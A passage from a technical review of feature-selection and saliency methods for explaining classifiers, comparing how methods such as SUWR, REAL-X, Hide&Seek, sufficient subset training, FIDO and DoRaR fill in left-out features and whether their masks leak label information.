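The guarantee can require selecting more features when some features make others unnecessary. In an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, exactly one of three features is 1 for any input, and each position stands for a different answer. A selector can keep just the feature that equals 1 without leaking anything, because that value already implies that the others are 0. SUWR can't do this because it has to choose its first feature before it has any information about the input. To predict with certainty, its best strategy is to reveal one feature and, if that is 0, a second, which takes 1.67 features on average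 instead of one.

The example depends on some combinations of values never occurring. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that if all combinations are possible, SUWR can reproduce every selector without leakage, but they have not been able to complete the proof.

### Accuracy, sparsity and overfitting

On the problem with ten binary features, SUWR came close to the limit from the linear program. Oosterhuis and colleagues then tested it with separate training and test data. The table gives results for the synthetic problem from the REAL-X experiment above. "Ideal selection" uses exactly the relevant features of each input.

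| Method | Inputs where it kept the switch | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0.558 |
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| Ideal selection | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818 |

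SUWR had the best AUROC apart from the ideal selection, both here and on the two other data sets with a switch. Its sparsity is less impressive. Each input has either three or five relevant features, and Oosterhuis and colleagues used this knowledge to limit SUWR to five rounds of one feature each. A selector that always kept five features, including all the relevant ones, would have an irrelevant share of 20%, the same as SUWR's. SUWR therefore seems to have used nearly all five rounds on most inputs.

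Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that the other methods did worse because leakage gives them more ways to overfit (learn patterns in the training data that don't hold for new data). A code based on left-out values could fail this way. But irrelevant features alone can cause severe overfitting on this data, since the network with all features had an AUROC of only 0.558. REAL-X kept the most irrelevant features of any selection method, which could explain its low score without any leakage.

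The REAL-X run also seems to have gone badly. With the same penalty on the same problem, Jethani and colleagues reported an irrelevant share of 10.7% and an AUROC of 0.782 for REAL-X. They also reported an AUROC of 0.803 for INVASE, which would cut SUWR's lead over INVASE from 0.018 to 0.007.

On images of digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X and than a concrete autoencoder, which keeps the same pixels for every image. On clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches of nine pixels each than the autoencoder was with ten. However, the autoencoder had chosen single pixels, and the patches were added around them afterwards, so it never learned which patches work best. On digits, SUWR's advantage over the autoencoder almost disappeared above 30 pixels.

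The order in which SUWR reveals features can be informative. In one image of a 3, the first three patches left 3 and 8 as the likely answers, and the prediction became 3 after SUWR revealed a blank fourth patch. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with gray, the prediction changed to 8. But each round requires another pass through the selector, so images with many pixels are slow to process unless SUWR reveals them in larger patches.

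### Copied features

Neither method scores the unselected features. REAL-X's predictor accepts any set of features, so it could score them, but the objective has no term for this.

If two features are exact copies of the answer, REAL-X leaves one out, just as joint training does. SUWR reveals one copy in the first round and then stops. In both cases, a new predictor trained on the unselected features is right 100% of the time.

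For the two noisy copies with a penalty of 0.2, SUWR always keeps $X_1$, and the remainder predicts the answer with 80% accuracy. REAL-X's best selector leaves even more information in the remainder. When the features agree, the remainder contains $X_2$ and a blank that shows they agree, and when they disagree, it contains both features. A new predictor can therefore reach 90% accuracy from the remainder, as much as from the full input, while REAL-X's own predictor reaches only 85% from the selected part.

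SUWR's guarantee also applies only to its own predictor. If SUWR is trained to imitate an existing network, it can still select a duplicate feature that the network never used, as L2X can.

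## Filling in the left-out features with random samples

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value in every position, so a selection method has to replace each left-out feature with something. The methods described so far mostly use a constant, such as zero or a special mark, so the predictor can identify which features the selector left out. Random values look like ordinary data, which makes the left-out features harder to identify.

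### Constants, marginal draws and conditional draws

Covert and colleagues sort explanation methods partly by how they remove a feature. Some methods set it to a fixed value. Others use marginal sampling, which draws a value from the feature's own distribution regardless of the other features, or conditional sampling, which draws a value that fits the kept features.

To see what each filling reveals, suppose half of all reviews are positive. Feature $a$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the rating, and $b$ is a copy of $a$. The selector infers the rating from other features and encodes it by keeping both $a$ and $b$ in positive reviews but only $a$ in negative ones.

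| Filling | What the predictor receives in place of $b$ in a negative review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A special mark | 100% |
| Marginal sampling | A coin toss, which differs from $a$ half the time | 75% |
| Conditional sampling | The value of $a$, as in real data | 50% |

With marginal sampling, $a$ and $b$ differ in a quarter of all reviews. They never differ in real data, so a mismatch means the review is negative. When they match, the best guess is "positive", which is right two-thirds of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. If $a$ had five copies instead of one, the same code would reach 98%, because five random values rarely all match $a$. Neighboring pixels are often near-copies, so marginal sampling may hide the mask poorly in images.

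Conditional sampling defeats this code, but it needs a model of how the features depend on each other, and that model has to work for any set of kept features.

None of the three fillings changes what the remainder contains, so an unselected copy of a selected feature can still predict the answer.

### Averaging over fill-ins

Senetaire and colleagues use multiple imputation, a technique from the statistics of missing data. It fills the gaps with random values several times and averages the predictions. If $\tilde{x}$ is the filled input and $f$ the predictor, the prediction for a mask $m$ is

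$$p(y \mid x, m) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

Suppose $f$ gives the true probabilities for complete inputs and the fill-ins come from conditional sampling. The average is then exactly the probability of the answer given the kept values:

$$\int p(y \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\, p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\text{rest}} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

In the earlier three-bit example, $c$ determines whether the answer follows $a$ or $b$, with 90% reliability. If the selector keeps only $a = 1$, there are four equally likely ways to fill in $b$ and $c$. The predicted probability that the answer is 1 is 0.9 in three of them and 0.1 in the fourth, where $b = 0$ and $c = 0$. The average is 0.7, which is the correct probability given only $a = 1$. REAL-X trains one network on random masks to estimate the same quantity. Multiple imputation can use a predictor trained on complete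 inputs, but it needs a good sampler.

The training objective also averages over the masks that the selector $s$ might draw. Apart from a limit or penalty on size, it maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{m \sim s(x_i)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[f(y_i \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

This objective takes the logarithm after averaging, whereas L2X, INVASE and REAL-X average the logarithms. Senetaire and colleagues show that those methods maximize a lower bound on it. The difference matters when some draws lead to poor predictions. If one draw gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average logarithmic loss is 1.20, but the logarithmic loss of the average probability is 0.69. In their experiments, Senetaire and colleagues approximated the averages with ten masks per input and one fill-in per mask.

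The guarantee that the average equals $p(y \mid x_S)$ does not apply to a predictor trained jointly with the selector on the filled inputs. Such a predictor can still adapt to the selector's choices. Senetaire and colleagues trained the two together in most of their experiments.

### The samplers

For images, Senetaire and colleagues tried several samplers, which differ in how much they use the kept pixels.

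- The simplest one copies the left-out pixels from a random image in a separate data set. Senetaire and colleagues call this marginal, although the copied pixels all come from the same image and therefore fit each other.
- Another sorts images into clusters. It finds the cluster center closest to the kept pixels and copies the left-out pixels from a random image in that cluster.
- A third fits a mixture of simple distributions to the images before training. It uses the kept pixels to calculate how likely each component of the mixture is, picks one at random with those probabilities, and draws the left-out pixels from it. Pixels within a component are independent, so this only approximates conditional sampling.
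- For photographs of faces, they also used a generative network that someone else had already trained.

### Results for multiple imputation

One test used the earlier synthetic data, with eleven independent features and a switch. Marginal and conditional sampling are the same when features are independent, so this test only compares filling with random samples to filling with constants. Each method had to keep a fixed number of features, from two to nine.

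On the data set where every input has five relevant features, random filling found more of them than filling with zeros did once the limit was close to five. It also did better than a predictor trained like REAL-X's. The other two data sets have three or five relevant features per input. On one of them, random filling was ahead once the limit approached five. On the other, it was usually ahead when the limit was above five, but the results varied more between runs. Random filling kept the switch as soon as the limit allowed.

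The choice of constant also affected the results. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a constant outside the range of real values, although they used zero in their own experiments. Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9 on the synthetic data. Constants outside the range from −1 to 1 made the selections and the accuracy much worse, even when the predictor was trained on random masks. In a second test, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the best constant was 3, and 0 gave poor results. Senetaire and colleagues point out that constant filling creates sudden jumps in the function the predictor has to learn, which are hard for a network to reproduce.

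Each image in that second test showed a handwritten digit and an item of clothing side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When methods kept about 10% of the pixels, filling in the rest from a mixture led to fewer such mistakes than filling it with constants, with similar accuracy.

One possible reason is that the mask itself can resemble data, in which case training on random masks does not fully protect the predictor. When left-out pixels were filled with the constant −1, the selector drew the shape of the digit in both halves of the image, although the predictor had trained only on random masks. A network that has never learned a code can still classify a 3-shaped pattern of blanks as a 3. Senetaire and colleagues also found that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X stayed about as accurate when they kept fewer pixels, as one would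 expect if the masks revealed the label.

In a third test, the model had to recognize whether a person in a photograph was smiling, and a good selection had to lie around the mouth. Random filling was no better than a constant in either selection or accuracy. This may be because only in this test did Senetaire and colleagues train the predictor first and then freeze it, so it could not learn a code from the selector under either filling.

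### How Hide&Seek works

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a selector and predictor together and fills in the left-out features with random values. Its mask is continuous instead of made up of zeros and ones, so it can replace a proportion of each feature, which Ellinson and colleagues compare to a dimmer. One training step runs as follows.

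1. The selector, called Hide, reads the input $x$ and gives each feature $j$ a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each feature, the method draws a replacement $\hat{x}_j$ from the values that this feature takes in the training data, ignoring all other features.
3. It mixes the two values: $z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$. For example, if the real value is 2, the replacement is −1 and the mask value is 0.8, the predictor receives 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4.
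4. The predictor, called Seek, makes its prediction from $z$.
5. Both networks change their weights to lower the loss

$$-\log \text{Seek}(y \mid z) + \frac{\lambda_t}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j.$$

Small changes in the mask now change the loss by small amounts, so ordinary gradient training works for both networks. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

The penalty rises during training. In pass $t$ out of $T$ through the data, it is

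$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}.$$

For the synthetic data, $T$ was 500 and $\lambda_{\max}$ was 0.3. Because the penalty grew in proportion to $t^2$, it was only a quarter of its final value halfway through. The aim is to let the predictor learn from many features first, because a heavy penalty at the start can trap the networks in a poor solution. When the penalty grew in proportion to $t$ instead, the share of relevant features that Hide&Seek found fell from 98% to 78%, averaged over six data sets. With an exponent of one half, it fell to 38%. Exponents from 3 to 5 worked about as well as 2.

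### What a partial mask gives away

Mixing real and random values can reveal more about a feature than its mask value suggests. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 and its mask value is 0.1, so it counts as left out and adds a tenth of the full penalty.

| Real value | Replacement | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four mixed values differ, so a predictor that can distinguish them always recovers the real value. The same is true for any mask value other than 0 and 0.5, although very small differences are hard for a network to detect.

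Features with continuous values reveal less. If both the real value and the replacement follow a standard normal distribution, a mask value of 0.4 gives a mixed value that has a correlation of 0.55 with the real one and contains about 0.27 bits of information about it, even though the feature counts as left out. In the synthetic data, where all features were of this kind, the learned masks closely matched the rules that produced the answers, so Hide&Seek does not seem to have relied on partial masks there.

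### A gap in the argument for conditional sampling

Ellinson and colleagues use marginal sampling because it is simple, but they argue that conditional sampling would rule out leakage completely, at least for masks of zeros and ones. Their argument has two steps. First, if the filled input $Z$ has the same distribution as the original input $X$, the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replacements, so leakage is impossible. Second, the distribution of the filled input splits into

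$$p(Z) = p(X_S)\, p(\hat{X}_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S),$$

which equals $p(X)$ exactly when the replacements come from conditional sampling.

A counterexample needs only three independent fair bits, $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. Let the answer $Y$ be 1 if $X_3$ and $X_4$ differ and 0 if they match, so $X_1$ is irrelevant. The selector computes $Y$ from $X_3$ and $X_4$, keeps $X_1$ if it equals $Y$, and otherwise keeps nothing. Random samples replace the bits it leaves out. Because the bits are independent, conditional sampling means tossing a new fair coin for each left-out bit.

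- In half of all inputs, $X_1$ equals $Y$. The selector keeps it, so the first bit of the filled input equals $Y$.
- In the other half, a coin toss replaces $X_1$, and the result equals $Y$ half the time.

The first bit of the filled input therefore equals $Y$ with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%, although the real $X_1$ predicts $Y$ no better than chance. The filled input still has the same distribution as the original. Its first bit is 0 or 1 equally often and the other two are new coin tosses, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8. Although the filled input doesn't show which bits are real, the predictor learns that the first bit usually matches $Y$.

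The example meets the stated conditions, since the mask consists of zeros and ones and the replacements come from conditional sampling. Only an unstated assumption in the formula for $p(Z)$ excludes it, namely that $S$ is the same set for every input. With a fixed set, the conclusion is correct, because the replacements depend only on the kept values and can't add information about the answer. But Hide&Seek is designed to choose a different set for each input. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the set depends on the input when discussing another sampling method in the same appendix, but not in their argument about leakage.

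When the set of selected features depends on the input, conditional sampling may not preserve the input distribution. For example, if a fair bit is kept when it is 1 and resampled when it is 0, the resulting bit is 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%.

Equal distributions of $X$ and $Z$ don't determine how $Z$ relates to the answer. In the example, the decision to keep $X_1$ depends on $X_3$ and $X_4$, which the selector leaves out, so the selector violates the no-leakage condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues even with random filling. Freezing a predictor trained on complete inputs would make this code useless, because the predictor's output would depend on the two new coin tosses and not on the first bit, so its accuracy would be 50%.

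Training favors the code only in some settings. If the selector may keep at most one feature, the code gives 75% accuracy, while always keeping the same feature gives 50%. If there is instead no limit but a penalty of $\lambda$ bits per feature, the total loss is $2\lambda$ for keeping both relevant bits, 1 bit for keeping nothing, and $0.811 + 0.5\lambda$ for the code. The code's loss is never the lowest of the three. But if the answer is 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1, keeping the relevant bits gives a loss of $3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.35$, the loss is then 1.05 for the relevant bits, 1 for nothing and 0.986 for the code, so training favors selecting the irrelevant feature by a small margin.

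### Hide&Seek on synthetic data

Ellinson and colleagues compared Hide&Seek with REAL-X, INVASE and L2X on the same kind of synthetic data. Three of the data sets have a switch that chooses between two of three formulas. One formula is the product of two features, another is a sum of four squares, and the third mixes several functions of four features. The table gives medians over 20 runs for the share of relevant features found and, in parentheses, the share of selected features that are irrelevant.

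| Formulas | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or squares | 99% (4%) | 98% (15%) | 90% (4%) | 44% (65%) |
| Product or mixed | 97% (3%) | 88% (9%) | 83% (1%) | 53% (57%) |
| Squares or mixed | 98% (4%) | 91% (4%) | 90% (9%) | 53% (47%) |

Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds per run and used roughly 3,000 weights, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE. L2X's low scores are partly due to a lack of data. In a single run with 1,000,000 training examples instead of 10,000, it found between 83% and 91% of the relevant features on these data sets.

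The comparison does not isolate the effect of random filling, because Hide&Seek also differs from the other methods in its continuous mask and rising penalty. The earlier switch results are more specific evidence, since Hide&Seek typically kept the switch and INVASE often left it out. But REAL-X, which fills gaps with zeros, kept it just as reliably, so random filling is not the only way to prevent this error.

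The advantage was smaller with 89 additional noise features. Hide&Seek then had F1 scores of 66, 77 and 70 on the three data sets with a switch. REAL-X scored 68 on each, and INVASE scored 53, 63 and 84. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models raised its scores to 73, 79 and 75.

### Hide&Seek on correlated data

Marginal sampling should be easiest to exploit when features are correlated, because a random replacement may not fit the other values. Ellinson and colleagues argue that exploiting it is still hard in practice, since the predictor has to learn how the features depend on each other and then recognize combinations that don't fit.

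They tested this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9. At every level, Hide&Seek had the best average F1 score and kept the switch in at least 99.4% of inputs, compared with at least 96.7% for REAL-X.

At a correlation of 0.9, a replaced switch should be fairly easy to spot. Four intact features predict its value to within a standard deviation of 0.35, while a random replacement differs from that prediction with a standard deviation of 1.37. But leaving the switch out would have reduced the penalty very little. In the main experiment, the penalty for keeping one feature is 0.3/11 = 0.027, so omitting the switch from half of all inputs would reduce the average penalty by 0.014 per input. Even a few additional prediction errors would outweigh that reduction. The result shows that Hide&Seek did not use this code under these settings, but a higher penalty or exact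 copies would be a harder test.

The credit card records with artificial labels, described earlier, are more realistic. On the three data sets with a switch, Hide&Seek had F1 scores of 74, 81 and 71, compared with 62, 66 and 52 for REAL-X and 57, 74 and 62 for INVASE. But 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

Without a switch, Hide&Seek scored 99, 67 and 100, so it was level with INVASE on two data sets but far behind on the second, where INVASE scored 100. The label in that data set depends on the bills from four consecutive months, and Hide&Seek found only two-thirds of these features. It still predicted the label better than INVASE, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.863. Consecutive bills are highly correlated, so a predictor may need only some of them. In predicting the customers' actual defaults, the two methods were almost equal (0.770 for Hide&Seek and 0.771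 for INVASE).

Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial features that imitate how the real ones depend on each other. This makes them closer to conditional sampling. On the independent features, knockoffs gave nearly the same results as marginal sampling, except on one data set, where the share of relevant features found fell from 98% to 89%. Marginal draws are already valid knockoffs when features are independent, so the loss probably came from errors in the generated values. Marginal sampling also did better on the correlated data.

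### Sufficient subset training

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a single network to classify an input and to select features that are enough to preserve its answer. They call the method sufficient subset training. Unlike the predictors described so far, this network predicts from the complete input.

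1. The network $h$ reads the input $x$ and produces class probabilities $h_1(x)$ and a list of scores $h_2(x)$, with one score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with scores of at least 0.5 form the selection $S$.
2. The method keeps the values of these features and fills the other positions with new values $z$.
3. The network classifies this filled input in a second pass.
4. Training lowers the sum of three losses, where $\text{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the network chose in the first pass:

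$$\text{CE}\big(h_1(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(h_1(x_S;\, z_{\text{rest}}),\, \hat{y}\big) + \xi\, \lVert h_2(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first loss penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes the network for giving a different answer on the filled input, and the third penalizes large selections. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned $\xi$.

Baseline filling sets the left-out features to a constant, and probabilistic filling sets them to random values. In theory, these random values should come from conditional sampling, but the experiments used uniform sampling. A third method, robust filling, changes each left-out pixel by at most 0.12 in the direction most likely to change the network's answer.

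The table shows the results for handwritten digits. The last three columns give the share of images for which the network's answer stayed the same under each way of filling in the left-out features.

| Filling in training | Pixels kept | Robust filling | Random filling | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| Random | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| Zeros | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

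The first two rows correspond to only about eleven and five of the 784 pixels. However, robust filling leaves every other pixel close to its real value, and Bassan and colleagues note that the random values for digits also stayed within a limited range, so the network still received most of the digit. When zeros replaced the left-out pixels, the same selections preserved the answer in only 12% and 8% of images, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The selection trained with zeros needed about 186 pixels, and it remained reliable under all three fillings.

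Even the third row does not rule out mask encoding, because the same network selects the pixels and is used to test whether they are enough. Bassan and colleagues found that when $\xi$ was close to zero, the selection stayed at about half of the pixels. They believe this half was arbitrary and came from the network's random starting weights. If so, the network had learned to classify from whatever pixels it kept, rather than to select better ones.

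On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method with robust filling kept 0.46% of each image and preserved the answer in 80.9% of cases. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, and training took about four times as long as usual. But each explanation took a fraction of a second, while two methods that search for a sufficient set after training needed more than four minutes per image.

For text, Bassan and colleagues used BERT and replaced left-out words with either its mask token or random words. On film reviews, selections trained with the mask token contained 29% of the text and preserved the answer in 98.1% of cases, while those trained with random words contained 50% and preserved it in 95.7%. Swapping the two fillings at test time lowered the preservation rates to 75.7% and 77.7%, respectively. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, selections trained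 with random words still preserved 93.1% of answers under the mask token, but those trained with the mask token preserved only 44.8% under random words. Random words are probably the harder condition because they can push the prediction toward another class, while a mask token has no meaning of its own.

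## Generated fill-ins with losses on both parts

Several methods for explaining image classifiers combine two of the remedies above by scoring both the selected region and the rest of the image, and filling the gaps with content meant to look natural. The explained classifier usually stays frozen, so it can't learn a code from the selector. The main risk is that the selector finds masks that the frozen classifier misreads.

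### The region that preserves and the region that destroys

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) introduced the Masking Model in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Covert and colleagues describe the model as scoring the features both inside and outside the selection. Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that gives a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

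In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region showed only one seal, including parts of its face and whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence for all the seals. The seals are redundant features, so a sufficient region can leave most of them in the unselected part.

Dabkowski and Gal look for one region that does both jobs. Their mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a fill image $A$ replaces what the mask removes:

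$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M).$$

With $f_c$ for the classifier's probability of class $c$, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 \text{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \text{AV}(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3 f_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

TV, the total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring mask values, and AV, the average mask value, penalizes large regions. The third term is low if the selected region preserves the class, and the fourth is low if the remainder does not. On ImageNet, $\lambda_3$ was 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ was 0.3. With this small exponent, removing evidence from the remainder still lowers the loss noticeably when little is left. Reducing the remainder's class probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 1.25, compared with 0.45 for an exponent of 1.

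The fill can introduce evidence that was not in the original image. A green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A mask can also add a pattern, barely visible to people, that stops the classifier from recognizing a cat. Dabkowski and Gal therefore vary the fill at random during training. Half the time they use a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise they use a random color with noise.

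Boxes drawn around the paper's masks missed the object in 36.9% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 43.1% for a method that searches each image for a region whose removal prevents correct classification. The paper also introduced the Saliency Metric, which crops the image to the box and measures how well the classifier still recognizes the class. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image, with shares below 5% counted as 5%, minus the logarithm of the class probability for the crop. Lower scores are better, and the paper's masks scored 0.318, close to the 0.284 for boxes drawn by people.

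The metric closely matches the training goal of finding a small sufficient region, so a good score partly reflects training. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) raises this concern about mask-based methods in general, which often optimize nearly the same quantity used to evaluate them. The metric also ignores everything outside the box.

### Filling gaps with a generative model

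In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) started from the same two aims but replaced blur and noise with generated content. (This is a different Chang from the lead author of *Invariant Rationalization*.) Their method, FIDO, uses a generative model to fill in the removed pixels from those that remain, which approximates conditional sampling. FIDO searches for about a minute per image to learn a separate probability of keeping each pixel.

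FIDO optimizes the preserving and destroying aims separately, without a combined loss. The destroying aim produced more artifacts, probably because a classifier with 1,000 classes has many wrong classes an image can be pushed toward. Chang and colleagues therefore used only the preserving aim in their remaining experiments, so the main results come from an objective that doesn't score the unselected part.

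They compared six fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Fill | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random color | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last two fills come from neural networks that complete images. CA-GAN, the stronger one, had by far the best Saliency Metric. Its ratio of box size to class probability was about 2.2 times smaller than blur's on average. But it also had the worst localization error, ten points worse than a box in the center of every image. Chang and colleagues argue that small, informative regions need not match boxes around whole objects. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the benefit of generated fills depends on the measure.

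Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found a problem with using this network for the preserving aim. When it had to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers or beaks. This may be one reason FIDO can keep so little, since the generator can multiply the evidence in a small kept patch.

They reversed the task, so that the generator replaces the object with background. Their method had a localization error of 24.03% on 2,000 images, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. The same method with blur had an error of 24.4%, so generated content accounted for only about seven of the 2,000 images. Generated content helped more on a test that blanks out pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability. The average probability fell from 0.153 to 0.131 (lower is better).

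Phang and colleagues tested generated fills and losses on both parts separately. With a frozen classifier, localization error was 39.8% when the loss scored only the selected region, 39.7% when it scored only the rest, and 35.7% with both losses. In a simpler version, whose selector received only the later layers of the classifier, generated fills increased the error from 36.1% to 39.4% with CA-GAN and 39.6% with another generative network. The available version of CA-GAN had been trained only on rectangular holes, which may explain part of its poor result, but the other network had been trained on irregular ones.

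### How DoRaR works

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) presents DoRaR, short for "double-sided remove and reconstruct". The method reconstructs both the selected and unselected parts of the input before the classifier receives them.

1. The selector reads the input $X$ and produces a mask $M$ that keeps a fixed number of units, for example four square chunks of 4 × 4 pixels.
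2. Random values $E$ fill the gaps in both parts, giving $X \odot M + E \odot (1-M)$ for the selected part and $X \odot (1-M) + E \odot M$ for the remainder. Each value comes from the same pixel position in the training data, so this is marginal sampling.
3. One generator, $G_1$, reconstructs a complete image from the selected part. Another, $G_2$, does the same from the remainder.
4. The frozen classifier makes a prediction for each reconstruction.
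5. The reconstruction losses $l_1$ (selected part) and $l_2$ (remainder) measure the average pixel difference from the original image. The prediction losses $l_3$ and $l_4$ measure how far the two predictions are from the classifier's prediction for the original.

$G_1$ minimizes $l_3 + \beta l_1$ and $G_2$ minimizes $l_4 + \beta l_2$, while the selector minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)(l_3 + \beta l_1) - \alpha(l_4 + \beta l_2).$$

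Qin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to the share of units that the selector keeps.

The generators and reconstruction losses address unnatural inputs. In an example with two features, $x$ separates the classes, but setting $y$ to zero moves the points into a region where the classifier's boundary is arbitrary. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which makes $y$ look essential. A generator can learn to replace $y$ with a suitable constant, so that the classifier separates the points by $x$ again.

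The generators don't prevent mask encoding. $G_1$ learns from a prediction loss, so if it recognizes a mask that stands for the digit 3, it can generate a 3. To prevent this, DoRaR relies on the random fill, which makes the mask harder to recognize, and on the losses on the remainder, which penalize a code that $G_2$ can also decode.

### How strong the protection is

Qin and colleagues support the second defense with a derivation based on $I(Y;A) - I(Y;R)$, the difference between the information about the answer in the selected part and in the remainder. They treat $I(Y;X \mid M)$, the information about the answer that the input adds to the mask, as a constant. But it falls as the mask carries more information about the answer, and it reaches zero when the mask encodes the answer perfectly.

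Treating the changing quantity as a constant makes codes look worse than they are. As with the three-player method, a perfect code that both generators can decode does as well as an honest selection whose evidence the remainder fully repeats. In this comparison, the error would make the code look worse by the full entropy of the answer.

When the selector keeps four of 49 chunks, $\alpha$ gives the losses on the remainder only 4/45, or 9%, of the weight of the losses on the selected part. If we ignore reconstruction, a perfect code that both generators can read then beats any honest selection whose prediction loss on the selected part exceeds 9% of its prediction loss on the remainder. For small selections, the random fill must therefore provide most of the protection. The fill should work well in the corners of digit images, where real pixels and random replacements are both almost always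 black, but less well near the digit, where independent draws often don't fit the neighboring pixels.

### Results on images

Qin and colleagues tested DoRaR on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). The frozen classifiers were 93% and 95% accurate on complete images. Qin and colleagues trained new generators for each finished selector, so the figures for the unselected part don't depend on how well $G_2$ adapted to the changing selector during training. VIBI is a jointly trained method.

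| Data and selection | REAL-X, selected part | REAL-X, remainder | VIBI, selected part | VIBI, remainder | DoRaR, selected part | DoRaR, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 chunks | 80.7% | 88.8% | 72.0% | 88.0% | 81.3% | 88.2% |
| MNIST, 8 chunks | 85.8% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, 12 chunks | 88.6% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 72.2% |
| MNIST, 24 chunks | 89.0% | 72.8% | 89.6% | 40.1% | 89.1% | 13.0% |
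| CIFAR-10, 4 chunks | 32.8% | 49.7% | 26.6% | 48.9% | 36.3% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 chunks | 39.9% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 pixels | 38.1% | 52.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 pixels | 44.3% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 49.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

On MNIST, DoRaR predicts about as well as REAL-X from the selected part. Its remainder is hardly less informative than REAL-X's when four chunks are selected, but nearly useless for prediction when 24 are. The weight $\alpha$ rises with the size of the selection, which fits this pattern, but a larger selection can also cover more of the evidence. MNIST digits fit into an area of 20 × 20 pixels, or 25 chunks, so selecting much the same 24 central chunks in every image would leave almost none of the digit in the remainder. Such a selection would be comprehensive but would show little about what distinguishes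 one image from another.

On CIFAR-10, the remainder predicts better than the selected part in every setting and for every method tested, and DoRaR lowers the remainder's accuracy by at most 2.5 points compared with REAL-X. The measurement is also doubtful, because the simple generators probably lose much of the information in the remainder. Four chunks cover only about 6% of a photograph, yet accuracy falls from 95% on the full image to about 50% on the remainder, whichever method chose the chunks.

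Qin and colleagues also tried every combination of the random fill, the reconstruction loss and the loss on the remainder, with four and eight MNIST chunks. The version with all three did best overall, and the one with none did worst. The reconstruction loss alone helped little.

### Results on mouse movements

In a third test, Qin and colleagues knew the correct explanation. They recorded the mouse movements of 18 people and altered half of the recordings by replacing the start of the last movement with four straight horizontal or vertical segments, each four points long. A classifier recognized altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy. Each explanation method had to select four segments.

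| Method | Share of selected features in the altered part |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 79.2% |
| DoRaR | 76.5% |
| Gradient | 32.7% |
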